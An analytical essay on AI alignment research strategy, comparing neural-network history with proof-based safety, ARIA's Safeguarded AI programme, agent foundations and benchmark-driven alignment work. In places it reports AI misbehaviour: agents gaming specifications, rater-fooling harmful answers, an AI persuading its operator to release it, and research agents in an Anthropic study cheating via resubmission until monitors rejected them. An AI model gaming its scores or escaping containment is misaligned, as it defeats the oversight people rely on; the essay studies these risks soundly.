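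The paper grades world models, specifications and verifiers by how much safety each would provide. World models range from a trained simulator that nobody can inspect to one that engineers have proved to be consistent with the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete account of what people might want, which nobody expects to write soon. Verifier grades run from 0 to 10, and only the top three give strong guarantees. Most current safety testing of language models would receive a low grade.

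### Reasons for investing now

The main reason to seek proof is that tests can find failures but cannot show that none remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Dalrymple and his co-authors compare this with bridge-building. They report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, whereas fewer than 0.4 per cent per decade did so once engineers had a deeper theory. Better materials presumably helped too, but nobody would now approve a large bridge based only on a few test crossings.

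They also argue that once researchers have good specifications and verification tools, proving each new system safe could take much less work. By contrast, a company has to repeat a thorough set of tests for every new model, which tempts it to cut corners. And because anyone can check a proof, rival companies or countries could confirm one another's safety claims without much trust, as countries did with inspections under nuclear treaties.

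Some early results would be useful even if the larger plan failed. Examples include chips that work only in approved places and computers that provably block anyone without the right credentials. Dalrymple and his co-authors want this work to go on alongside testing, as part of a portfolio. They call their approach "underexplored" and say that it deserves substantially more money. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, an early description of a British programme that Dalrymple designed, likewise said that very little research had gone into quantitative guarantees.

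None of these reasons involves the vindication of neural networks, although Bengio could have told that story from experience. The precedents are bridges, aircraft certification and arms control. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the paper, has since added two more. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) compares securing the world's software with the work that prevented the millennium bug from causing a disaster in 2000. Elsewhere she compares her hopes for a new mathematical language to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, on which most modern databases rest. All these are examples of careful engineering rather than of an unpopular idea that turned out to be right, so anyone who defends proof-based safety by pointing to neural networks is adding that analogy themselves.

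### What engineers have already proved

The analogy does fit in one important respect, because formal verification has had successes in narrow domains comparable to those of neural networks in the 1990s, which were reading cheques while leading researchers doubted their wider promise. The CompCert compiler, which translates source code into instructions for a processor, has a proof that the translation preserves the meaning of the code. The seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system, has a proof that it meets its specification. Chip makers prove that arithmetic circuits are correct, a practice that spread after a faulty division unit in the Pentium processor cost Intel hundreds of millions of dollars in 1994.

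The most convincing test came from HACMS, a programme the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. Its teams built verified control software for vehicles, including a crewed helicopter, and expert attackers could not break it. Similar evidence vindicated neural networks at ImageNet, where people with every reason to find a failure had also looked for one.

Even these guarantees cover only what the mathematical model includes. Attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware, which the proofs had left out. Dalrymple and his co-authors propose extending the proofs to the processors, memory and sensors.

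The other limit is the labor that proofs require. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for research proposals, gives the figures. CompCert took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof. Verifying seL4 took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. At that rate a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years, and effort has usually grown faster than code size. Ammann admits that formal methods "remain a specialist's instrument". Supporters now expect this to change, because AI systems have started to write the proofs.

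### A different kind of neglect

Proof-based safety comes from the side of AI that opposed the connectionists. Dalrymple and colleagues trace their three-part design to the General Problem Solver, an early symbolic AI program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. The mathematical tools of proof-based safety come from logic. When Rosen and Widrow were giving up on neural networks, military funders gave most of their AI money to laboratories working on rules and logic. Formal verification has also had public money in later decades, as HACMS shows.

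Formal verification also had prominent critics. In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis wrote that program verification was "bound to fail". In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that it could not, even in theory, fully guarantee how a program would perform, because a proof is about an abstract model and not the physical machine. Research continued, and Ammann names cost as a key reason why verification never became standard in industry. At seL4's prices companies had good reason not to use it, and if they adopted it once proofs became cheaper, that would not show they had been wrong earlier. The neglected part is applying these methods to general-purpose AI, which has been a research programme for only a few years. Its small size is weak evidence either way, since few people have yet tried it and left.

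The connectionists also had to wait for data and computing power, which other industries supplied. Supporters of proof-based safety can hope for something similar from AI companies, but this would help with only one of the three parts, and the most serious criticism concerns the other two.

### Writing down the open world

Dickson (2024) made this criticism in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. A tank has a few variables and simple rules, but he argued that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even if they had, nobody could measure the state of the world accurately enough to derive strong guarantees from them. Engineers have known about such limits for decades, and he was puzzled that leading advocates dismissed them.

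Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic made a similar argument about biology in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thought one kind of proposal required something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and pointed out that the function of about 40 per cent of human RNA is unknown.

DNA synthesis shows how much a safety proof depends on its specification. Dalrymple and his co-authors list a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens among their easy early projects. If "certain pathogens" means a fixed list of sequences, the proof is easy, because the machine only has to compare strings of letters. But someone could alter a listed sequence slightly and still make something dangerous. Dalrymple and his co-authors also describe a more ambitious system that would reject any sequence that might help to produce a pathogen or a toxin. Its world model would have to relate molecular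 structure to disease, and Hatfield-Dodds's objection is very strong in that case.

The weakest of the authors' several replies is that the most feared AI systems are supposed to carry out complicated plans reliably, and if AI can predict the world well enough to do this, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But a saboteur has to understand only one weak point, while a guarantee has to cover everything relevant that could go wrong. An AI could also have an accurate model of the world that no human could read.

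Another reply is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is true, and it is useful because a regulator can challenge an assumption that engineers have written down. But a proof built on bad assumptions may provide no more safety than a good set of tests.

A more promising reply is to let AI write the models and specifications. Language models can already turn a description of a system into a program, and they could propose specifications, criticise them and look for cases in which two candidates disagree. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes a related approach, in which an agent learns a predictive model as it acts and builds a symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. Earlier work has shown that the error in such an abstraction can sometimes be measured.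 The approach remains a research vision, and old measurements may no longer apply when an agent enters a new situation.

AI is much better suited to writing proofs than to writing specifications. A program of a few hundred lines can check a proof, so the AI that found it need not be trustworthy, but no program can confirm that a specification captures what people want. If it captures only something close, a capable system may satisfy the wording and defeat the purpose, as the boat-racing agents did when they circled for points. People therefore have to read the specifications, and Ammann agrees in *Safeguarded AI* that trust will depend increasingly on this review as AI produces more proofs. She wants tools that show reviewers the hidden assumptions and awkward cases, but nobody yet knows how well people would use them on a specification thousands of pages long.

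The best reply is to confine the guarantees to settings that people can describe. Engineers can define a collision without defining what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, so they may be able to specify the safety of a whole car even when they can't specify its image recognition. They can also approve a system for a limited period and recheck it before it continues. This approach works well for flight controllers and could work for power grids, but it leaves out many ordinary uses of AI. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, someone would have to settle what counts as harm and model what people do with the advice.

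Even bounded settings take a lot of work to describe. A team working on medicine supply chains for the British programme interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library of mathematical models before it could identify the most promising uses.

### ARIA changes direction

That programme, Safeguarded AI, is the main publicly funded effort in the field. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gave it £59 million, and Dalrymple was its first director. It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". ARIA divided the work into mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. By April 2025 it had nine teams working on applications, according to the University of Oxford's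 *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

Late in 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part, for which it had set aside £18 million. Dalrymple explained in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought companies would soon supply most of the abilities he had planned to pay for. Applications were about to close, and he had already concluded he would probably choose no winner. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools, which it now wants any kind of AI system to be able to use.

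ARIA then dropped a planned second round of work on systems that control physical processes, though existing projects will run to their scheduled end. The programme's current page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that progress in AI had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk systems might not become openly available. A gatekeeper is less useful as a demonstration if people can get the same dangerous abilities without going through one. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Ammann replaced him as director. Her May 2026 thesis for the programme adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely and that the aim is now to make society more resilient.

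The applications work now starts with cybersecurity. ARIA argues that an attack made only by sending data to a computer has to exploit behaviour that the code's designers did not intend. If engineers can specify all the acceptable behaviour and prove that the code stays within it, the attacker has nothing to exploit. ARIA deliberately leaves out deception of staff, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical leaks. By the estimates that ARIA uses, the attacks it does cover account for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks.

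ARIA concedes that a specification may be incomplete and that a list of threats may omit real ones, so it also tests the work by attacking it. In each eight-week cycle, teams spend six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent group spends a week trying to break it, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing a harder target. ARIA is putting £22 million into eight such projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. It is still inviting proposals, with the next cut-off on 31 October 2026.

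ARIA says it made these changes because AI is progressing quickly, and it does not concede that its critics were right about the open world. But it has moved to the kind of problem where their objection is weakest. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software but says it is no substitute for work on AI safety. He is partly right. A verified enclosure could improve safety by preventing an AI agent from escaping through a software fault, but it could not stop the agent from giving bad advice or persuading its operator to let it out. If ARIA's components withstand their attackers, that will be good evidence for verified software but much weaker evidence for the original plan.

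The new plan also depends more on mainstream alignment work than the old one did. ARIA expects large numbers of AI agents to help write the models and specifications as well as the proofs, and people will have to review far more than they could write themselves. One of Ammann's open questions is whether the programme should assume that leading AI models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

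## The opposing reading: neural networks won against theory-first research

Critics of the three agendas can draw a different lesson from the same history. Neural networks were unpopular, but they were also an empirical method. Researchers built them, trained them on data and kept whatever scored better. Agent foundations and proof-based safety are also unpopular, but most of the building and testing now happens in mainstream alignment work. On this reading, learning from data at a growing scale won out over attempts to design intelligence from researchers' own understanding of it.

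### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit computing power win in the end by a large margin. He thinks researchers keep making the mistake of planning as if their computing power will stay constant, which would leave adding human knowledge about the problem as the only way to improve a system. But computing gets cheaper so quickly that, in slightly longer than a typical project lasts, a simpler method that can use the extra power overtakes theirs. Researchers could in principle pursue both approaches, but in practice each takes time from the other, people get attached to their approach, and hand-written knowledge makes a program more complicated and harder to scale.

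Sutton's first example is chess. A chess position offers about 35 moves, so looking one move further ahead (by either player) multiplies the positions to examine by about 35. A standard shortcut skips lines that a sensible opponent would never allow, which at best cuts the factor to about 6. If computing power doubles every two years, the same program can look one move further every five years or so without any new ideas about chess. In 1997 a machine that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Most computer-chess researchers had been working on methods based on human understanding of the game, and Sutton recalls that they "were not good losers". They said that brute force was not a general strategy or the way people played.

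Computers took another twenty years to master Go. The game offers about 250 moves per position, so looking one move further takes about 16 times as much computation, even with the shortcut of alpha-beta pruning. Search worked in Go once programs also learned, by playing against themselves, to judge how good a position was.

In the 1970s, DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states that each produce sounds with certain probabilities. The statistical methods won, and deep learning later did much better with even less built-in knowledge. In computer vision, early programs searched for edges or tried to match objects to tube-like solids, and later ones used hand-designed methods for describing small patches of an image. Modern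 networks build in little more than convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image.

Sutton chose these four cases and doesn't try to count exceptions. They also fit the history of neural networks imperfectly. The 1997 chess machine owed little to learning, and grandmasters helped its designers tune its judgement of positions by hand. Hidden Markov models come from mathematical statistics. In all four cases, the losing approach was hand-written knowledge of a subject, which is different from mathematical theory. The support-vector machine is a better example of theory losing, since its guarantees impressed the reviewers who rejected neural networks. Anyone who uses Sutton's essay against theoretical alignment research therefore needs a further argument.

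### Alignment as an empirical science

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued in 2023 that basically all progress in deep learning had been empirical, often through "dumb hacks and intuitions", and he expected progress in aligning such systems to come the same way. He was very sceptical that MIRI's abstract work on decision theory would help. He also doubted Paul Christiano's attempt to find mathematical arguments about how neural networks behave, though he called Christiano the most respected alignment researcher in most circles.

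Aschenbrenner also criticized the mainstream. He estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers and perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning. He compared interpretability to studying fundamental physics with particle colliders when a reactor is about to start. Companies were training models on human ratings, and he expected this to fail once the models' work became too complicated for people to judge. He admired experiments that reproduce this future difficulty in present-day models. One tried to detect a model's honesty without human labels, because people could not supply reliable ones for a system that knew more than they did. This kind of research still needed theory to work out which experiments would be informative.

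He based his forecast on one field's habits and offered it as an expectation. Other safety researchers have supported it with the history of computer vision. In the 1980s the field treated vision as applied mathematics and worked on geometry, probability and control theory. Very clever people did this for years without getting computers to recognise objects reliably. The geometry was sound, and engineers still use it to reconstruct scenes from photographs, but it didn't solve recognition. These researchers conclude that a field can't choose what kind of solution its problem has.

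They add that theories about deep learning are fragile. One way of measuring error used to work noticeably better than another for predicting pixels, but the difference later disappeared. They also ask what someone worried about AI safety in the late 2000s could have usefully done. Almost no technique invented then would still apply, because deep learning replaced the methods of the time, but datasets and trained people would have lasted. This is a serious warning to theorists, but it also applies to mainstream techniques if something replaces language models, as Byrnes and Ruthenis expect.

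### The analogy turned round

John Wentworth, who proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, accused most mainstream alignment researchers of working on whatever was easy to study. A commenter partly agreed, but compared critics like Wentworth to the older language and vision researchers who had insisted that neural networks missed the essence of the problem. Those researchers said that networks learned grammar without meaning, or had no model of the world, so making them bigger brought nobody closer to real intelligence.

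The commenter thought this had been a reasonable belief, since networks were, and to some extent still are, shallow pattern-matchers. The mistake was to conclude that no progress was happening because no network had yet reproduced everything people can do. Research may make progress on a hard problem without seeming to address its central difficulty. In the commenter's view, at least 90 per cent of the papers at a leading machine learning conference are useless for building AGI, yet AI has advanced alarmingly fast.

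Wentworth accepted that most work in any field is bad, but complained that in alignment the most popular work was bad too. He proposed asking whether a piece of work would still be relevant once researchers had solved the rest of the problem and several things had changed in unpredictable ways. The commenter replied that popularity had been a poor guide in AI as well. Many academics disliked GPT-2, the 2019 language model, and hardly anyone noticed the paper on scaling laws, which showed that models improve predictably with size. When GPT-2 wrote a passable story about unicorns, nobody knew whether this was a first step towards AGI or a random amusement.

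Wentworth and the commenter agreed that interpretability might turn out to matter. Wentworth said it would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if there were about ten times as much time as there seemed to be. They disagreed about most of the other work the commenter listed, such as deliberately building small models that misbehave and finding ways for people to supervise AI systems smarter than they are. Wentworth thought this work was basically useless except as political demonstrations. Another participant complained that critics who share the concerns of agent foundations repeat their general objection without engaging with the details of the papers they dismiss.

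The reversed analogy is a good answer to the claim that the mainstream can't be making progress because it avoids the hard part, but it doesn't show that the mainstream is making progress. Language researchers who doubted neural networks could watch them translate, summarise and answer questions, and most observers eventually counted that as evidence of progress, though some linguists still don't. Wentworth's doubts are about systems much cleverer than people, and good behaviour in today's models is weak evidence about those. Mainstream alignment work also has most of the people and money, whereas the connectionists were neglected.

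### What Yudkowsky wrote about neural networks

The reversed analogy is especially awkward for MIRI, because Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted neural networks. Arguments about his record often confuse his view that neural networks were unlikely to lead to general intelligence with his view that they would be unsafe if they did. Both views appear in his writing, but only the first has clearly turned out wrong.

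In a 2007 post about originality, Yudkowsky made fun of people outside the field who thought of neural networks as the daring alternative to symbolic AI. The idea had been around for three decades, he wrote, and "Still no general intelligence." MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?* dates his fullest treatment of the subject to 17 November 2008 and says its main point is that logical and connectionist systems are just two designs out of many. Yudkowsky argued there that the failure of symbolic AI was no reason to believe in networks, which had also failed to produce real AI for 30 years, though he did not think this fact alone proved anything. He was not championing symbolic AI either, since he expected it to fall short of general intelligence even on a computer the size of the moon.

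Under that post, a commenter using Marvin Minsky's name defended *Perceptrons*. Yudkowsky replied that the book's results still stood, and added, "I'm no fan of neurons; this may be clearer from other posts." In the weeks before and after the post, he wrote that an artificial network resembled a brain about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim. He also pointed out that people had built machines with flapping wings to imitate birds, and that these had failed to fly. In December 2008 he listed five ways people hoped to build an AI without understanding intelligence, including running the most advanced neural network algorithms on very powerful computers. The only ones he was confident would eventually work were two others, copying a human brain exactly and repeating evolution.

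The November post also uses the history of neural networks to argue for starting alignment theory early. Yudkowsky found backpropagation so simple in hindsight that he would have guessed it took between five minutes and three days to invent. By his count it took seventeen years, from the perceptron of 1957 to 1974. He concluded that people who wanted to postpone the theory of safe AI because AI was 30 years away were being foolish, since even easy mathematics can take decades. Yudkowsky, a founder of agent foundations, is therefore using the neural network precedent himself, but to show how slowly mathematics can advance, not to argue that neglected ideas are right.

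Backpropagation was in print by 1970, so the delay was thirteen years. One reader objected that a similar problem would take less time now, with far more researchers and better communication. Yudkowsky only needed to show that a late start is risky, and this case does show that, though a single case can't show how long alignment theory will take.

He stated his doubts about safety most clearly in a 2008 book chapter on AI and global risk. He wrote that neural networks are opaque and that the people who had improved them were not thinking about the long-term problems of making AI safe. He wanted an AI that could rewrite itself repeatedly while keeping exactly the same goal. He feared a world with powerful, mature AI techniques that nobody could use to build a safe system without redoing decades of work. These concerns have held up much better. Researchers have since learned a good deal about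 the insides of neural networks, but they still can't tell from them what a large model is trying to do.

Yudkowsky later conceded part of the first claim. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said he had not expected stacking more layers of transformers to lead all the way to AGI, and that GPT-4 was "past where I thought this paradigm is going to take us". Asked whether his intuition had been wrong, he said yes. In a talk the same year, he guessed that AI smarter than humanity was zero to two transformer-sized breakthroughs away. He was conceding a point about transformers, which did not exist in 2008, but his critics tend to extend it to everything he had written about neural networks.

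Some critics have gone further and said that he still favoured symbolic AI around 2015. One of them later checked the old online discussions, found that he had misremembered important details, and told readers to treat his recollections as unreliable.

Defenders read the 2008 posts as attacks on bad reasoning. On this reading, Yudkowsky was saying that sharing one feature with the brain does not make a machine intelligent, and a person can believe that and still expect networks to succeed for other reasons. Defenders also point out that networks were very unimpressive at the time. One leading laboratory's main achievements were wins in handwriting recognition contests. By one account, nearly everyone was wrong about the timing. Even Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who expected human-level AI in the 2020s, relied for half of his expected progress on neuroscience discoveries that turned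 out to matter little.

A less convincing defence is that Yudkowsky may have seen the potential of neural networks and kept quiet so as not to encourage anyone. Critics answer that he mocked the idea at length. If he had wanted credit for a secret prediction, he could have published it in encrypted form and revealed it later.

The defenders are right about the logic of individual passages, but the posts taken together show someone who expected little from neural networks. His more important mistake was thinking that building an AI would require a deep understanding of intelligence. He wrote that it is hard to build a flying machine if all you know about flight is that birds somehow do it. One critic answered with the Montgolfier brothers, who thought that smoke lifted their balloon. They built a balloon that flew despite having the wrong theory, after watching cloth float over a fire.

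A reviewer of Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Soares complained that the technology had changed completely since 2008 while MIRI's conclusions had not. A MIRI employee replied that the choice between symbolic AI and deep learning was never central to the case that AI is dangerous. Nobody can predict Stockfish's moves in a chess game, but anyone can predict that it will beat a person, and Yudkowsky likewise claims to know the outcome without knowing how it will come about. The employee added that deep learning makes things worse, because developers now grow systems that they don't understand.

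This reply is fair, but if the danger is the same whatever AI is made of, then the arrival of systems trained on human writing should not reassure anyone, even though they may have absorbed human values along with human language. Some critics think it should, and that the main question is how much. Yudkowsky's wrong forecast is a reason to trust him less about which techniques will work, but it doesn't answer his arguments about goals.

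### Capable is not the same as safe

In Sutton's examples, researchers scored programs by measures that were hard to game, such as whether a program won a match or transcribed the right words. They could therefore rely on more computing power to produce better programs. For safety, the score is usually somebody's judgement of the system's behaviour, and that judgement can be wrong.

Suppose that one possible answer in 10,000 is harmful but so persuasive that human raters give it the top mark. A system that generates ten answers and keeps the highest-rated has about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding such an answer. A system that generates 100,000 will almost certainly find at least one, and typically about ten. This invented example shows why extra search can improve a chess program but make a badly supervised assistant worse. Aschenbrenner accepts this point, which is close to his own reason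 for thinking that human ratings will stop working.

Sutton's advice may even make alignment harder. He wants researchers to build in only methods of discovery and let the system do the discovering, because the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". This helps in chess, but for safety it means that nobody has written down the system's goals or knows exactly what they are. This opacity worried Yudkowsky in 2008, and a person can accept Sutton's whole essay and become more worried about alignment as a result.

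The victory of neural networks is strong evidence about which systems safety research must apply to. If companies build AI out of huge trained networks, a safety plan that requires some cleaner design is useless unless someone can make that design competitive. One critic of Yudkowsky argued that it doesn't help to say other approaches would have been safer if none of them ever had a chance. But the victory gives little evidence about which research on trained networks is right. Wentworth and his opponent both accepted that neural networks had won, but still disagreed about almost every line of work except interpretability.

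Deep learning researchers are often surprised by their own systems, so it would be odd if safety researchers could predict those systems' behaviour by thinking alone. This is a good reason to test theories on trained networks wherever possible, but the tests may not reveal failures that appear only in much more capable systems.

### How much of the objection is left for each agenda

Brain-like AGI safety largely escapes this objection, because Byrnes is betting on a general learning algorithm, the kind of method Sutton's argument favors. The objection still applies to the reward function, since Sutton would probably distrust any simple account of the human social instincts that Byrnes hopes to learn from. But a system that learns from reward needs a source of reward, and the main alternative, learning the reward from human ratings, has the weakness described above. Geoffrey Hinton's experience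 is a smaller warning, against copying the brain too closely. He ended the backpropagation paper by suggesting that researchers look for methods more like the brain's, and he was still looking in 2022. He has said that this search convinced him that backpropagation was better, which was one reason he began to worry about superintelligence.

Proof-based safety allows the controller to be a neural network, so the objection applies only to the world model and the specification. Experts who wrote these by hand for biology or human behaviour would be repeating what the early vision and speech researchers tried. Most of the objection holds in those fields, but it is much weaker for software. Finding proofs suits Sutton's methods because a proof checker gives a score that is very hard to game. Developers can therefore apply as much search and learning as their computing power allows, much as they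 did in chess. This helps explain why ARIA could cancel its own machine-learning work and rely on companies to supply that ability.

This reading applies most strongly to agent foundations. The hope in 2008 was that people would first understand intelligence and then build a safe AI out of parts they understood, but the methods that Yudkowsky doubted succeeded instead. MIRI's older work on self-modifying agents came out of that hope. Later work, which looks for facts true of any agent, does not depend on it, and Wentworth's hypothesis implies testable claims about trained networks. Sutton's remark about the complexity of minds directly challenges that hypothesis, because an irredeemably complex concept will be hard to find inside an AI. Neither man has settled the matter, and experiments on neural networks are probably the best way to settle it.

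## Whether unpopular work could show results while it was unpopular

Neural networks had results to show before they became popular. A funder in 1995 or 2005 could have looked at error rates and paying customers without having to share Hinton's confidence. This evidence would not have been enough to predict how successful neural networks would become, but it would have shown that the work was producing something.

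### What a funder could have seen before 2012

The best-known demonstration of the 1980s was NETtalk, a neural network that learned to read English aloud. *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) describes how the network took in text through a window seven letters wide and chose the phoneme, or basic speech sound, for the middle letter. A commercial synthesiser then turned the phonemes into speech. After 50 passes through 1,024 words of a child's recorded conversation, the network got 95 per cent of the phonemes right. On the next 439 words from the same child, which it had not trained on, it got 78 per cent.

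Another version of NETtalk was trained on the 1,000 most common English words. It never got beyond 82 per cent on those words with no units between input and output, but reached 98 per cent with 120 such units, which shows the value of the extra layer that Widrow and Rosen had been unable to train. The larger network scored 77 per cent on a dictionary of 20,012 words, and 90 per cent after five training passes through the same dictionary, so the higher figure is for words it had practised. Even 90 per cent is not very good, because if errors were independent, a word of five phonemes would come out entirely right only about 59 per cent of the time. DECtalk, the synthesiser that supplied the voice, could already turn text into speech using a stored table of irregular words and a set of rules, and a customer in 1987 would have bought it instead. Sejnowski and Rosenberg wanted to study how networks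 store information.

Cheque reading was better evidence. Banks considered an automatic reader worth buying if it could read half of all cheques with an error rate below 1 per cent and leave the rest to clerks. LeCun's group built one of the first systems to do this. On 646 machine-printed business cheques, it read 82 per cent correctly, misread 1 per cent and passed on 17 per cent. Its predecessor had read 68 per cent correctly with the same error rate. Systems integrators ran an independent test in 1995 and found the system better than the other commercial readers. By 1998 it was reading millions of cheques a day.

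By 2005 the comparison with rival methods was much closer. The standard test used 60,000 images of handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. A simple linear classifier misread 12 per cent of the test digits. LeCun's best single network misread 0.8 per cent in 1998, and a combination of three networks misread 0.7 per cent. But support-vector machines had already reached between 0.8 and 1.4 per cent, and they had the theoretical guarantees that reviewers liked. They needed far more computation for each digit, but that mattered to banks rather than conference reviewers. A funder could fairly have concluded that neural networks worked but were no more promising than other methods.

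The results in speech recognition were clearer. From 2009, deep networks matched or slightly beat the best systems on a small standard test of phoneme recognition, with an error rate of 20.7 per cent against 21.7 for a strong conventional system. In later tests on recorded telephone conversations, a conventional system trained on 309 hours of speech got 27.4 per cent of the words wrong. Replacing the component that matches sounds to speech units with a deep network cut the error rate to 18.5 per cent. Conventional systems needed nearly seven times as much training speech, and several rounds of adjustment to each speaker, to do as well.

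The gap was larger on photographs than on handwritten digits, where the leading methods had been tenths of a percentage point apart. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described a network with 60 million parameters. The ImageNet contest allowed five guesses for each photograph, and a version of the network missed the right label 15.3 per cent of the time, against 26.2 per cent for the next entry. That is about 42 per cent fewer errors.

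### Why benchmarks could settle the dispute

A benchmark is a shared task with a fixed dataset and a scoring rule. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) trace the importance of benchmarks in AI to the American military's frustration with the field. DARPA's programme managers had often lacked the expertise to judge the projects they paid for. According to a history DARPA commissioned, the managers judged progress partly from the "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness" at researchers' presentations.

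In 1985 a DARPA manager named Allen Sears proposed a contest in speech recognition. Teams would run their programs on new recordings, and the program that transcribed the most words correctly would win the grant. Every team had to share its methods. The first contest, in 1987, had two entrants, and a hidden Markov model narrowly beat Carnegie Mellon's system of hand-written rules. The following year, with five more teams competing, the hidden Markov model won decisively. These contests came more than a decade after the one Sutton describes. Linguists had dismissed the winning method, which was statistical but not a neural network, as "dumb engineering".

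The contest worked because nobody had to like the winning method or believe the theory behind it. The scoring rule was fixed before anyone knew who would win, and the test recordings were hidden, which made it hard to tailor a program to them. Losers could still object that counting wrong words is crude, since it penalises a missing "the" as heavily as a missing "not", but that objection is not very persuasive from a researcher who raises it only after losing. A researcher who loses badly can also copy the winner. Koch and Peterson counted papers at 14 leading AI conferences and found that work on neural networks began to grow rapidly in 2013, while work on rival methods stayed roughly level.

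A benchmark helps an unpopular method only if it already does well on a task that someone has turned into a test. In the 1990s and 2000s several kinds of model had similar scores, and Koch and Peterson report that theoretical appeal and fashion helped to decide which was popular. They also think benchmarks have since made the field more conservative. If a paper needs a leading score to be accepted, the safest career move is to slightly improve the leading method. A method that was competitive but awkward to train, as neural networks were in 2005, would probably have a harder time today.

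### The same test for the three agendas

A funder could ask what each alignment agenda has produced that an opponent would accept, and what result would make its supporters abandon it. The answers differ a good deal from one agenda to another.

Proof-based safety has the best record, because its verified software has survived professional attackers and even a critic like Hatfield-Dodds favours it. A comparable result for the larger plan would be a proof about a system that deals with biology or human behaviour, followed by evidence that the system stayed safe in use. ARIA has also shown it will drop a hypothesis, as it did when powerful AI became more openly available than it had expected.

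Supporters could explain away any failure, because when an attacker gets into a verified system, the proof is usually still valid and the specification or the world model was wrong. A funder should therefore decide in advance which breaches count as failures. For ARIA's present projects, a sensible rule would be to count any successful attack of a kind the programme claims to cover, whichever part was at fault.

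The clearest result in agent foundations is the theorem on logical induction. An opponent can accept the proof and still deny that it makes any AI safer. A benchmark can't settle whether the theorem is relevant to safety until people agree on a task. Wentworth's natural abstractions hypothesis comes closest to having such a task, because researchers can compare the concepts in separately trained networks.

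Soares's case for theory is much harder to test, because he expects little warning before the sharp left turn. He and Yudkowsky stopped backing the work mainly because time was short, and no experiment had gone against them. A funder who wants a stopping rule would have to set one, such as a deadline for Altair's group to produce a theory definite enough to check.

Byrnes's forecast would clearly fail if a language model passed his billion-dollar company test. That would come too late to save a funder any money, and he doesn't count smaller improvements against his view. His research on human social instincts could produce earlier results. Neuroscientists could test a claim about which circuits in the hypothalamus make people care about others, and someone who expects language models to reach AGI could accept the answer. Engineers could also test his ideas about reward functions in small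 simulated agents, though success there wouldn't show that the ideas would work on a superintelligence.

A funder who insisted on visible results in 1970, before anyone could train several layers, would also have rejected neural networks. The funder would have kept making that mistake for about fifteen years, but would have been right to reject many other ideas that never produced results.

### Alignment work that can be scored

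Mainstream alignment researchers can use benchmarks directly for failures they already know how to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten such failures for *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study published in August. These included deception, revealing private information, giving in to a user's false belief, and answering confidently without knowing the answer. They had AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods to reduce each failure in a small open model.

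Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, wrote a short paper proposing a method, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program then scored the result on three to five public benchmarks by the share of the possible improvement it achieved. For example, raising a model from 60 to 80 per cent scored 0.5, because it closed half the gap to 100. The program combined the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together, so a method that did nothing on one benchmark scored zero overall. It also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

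The agents never saw the test questions, and they did not know that Chen and colleagues had held back one more benchmark for each failure. Monitoring programs rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. Of the 1,601 attempts, 39 involved cheating. In most of these, agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the 39 produced a method that the study reports.

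For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on the benchmark the agents did not know about. The gains also held when the researchers applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly all audits where another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour over several conversation turns. When the agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others, which suggests that a single score is a poor guide even to the failure it is supposed to measure.

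Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people to compete. All had worked in technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. Each could spend up to eight hours on an idea, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers earned $150.

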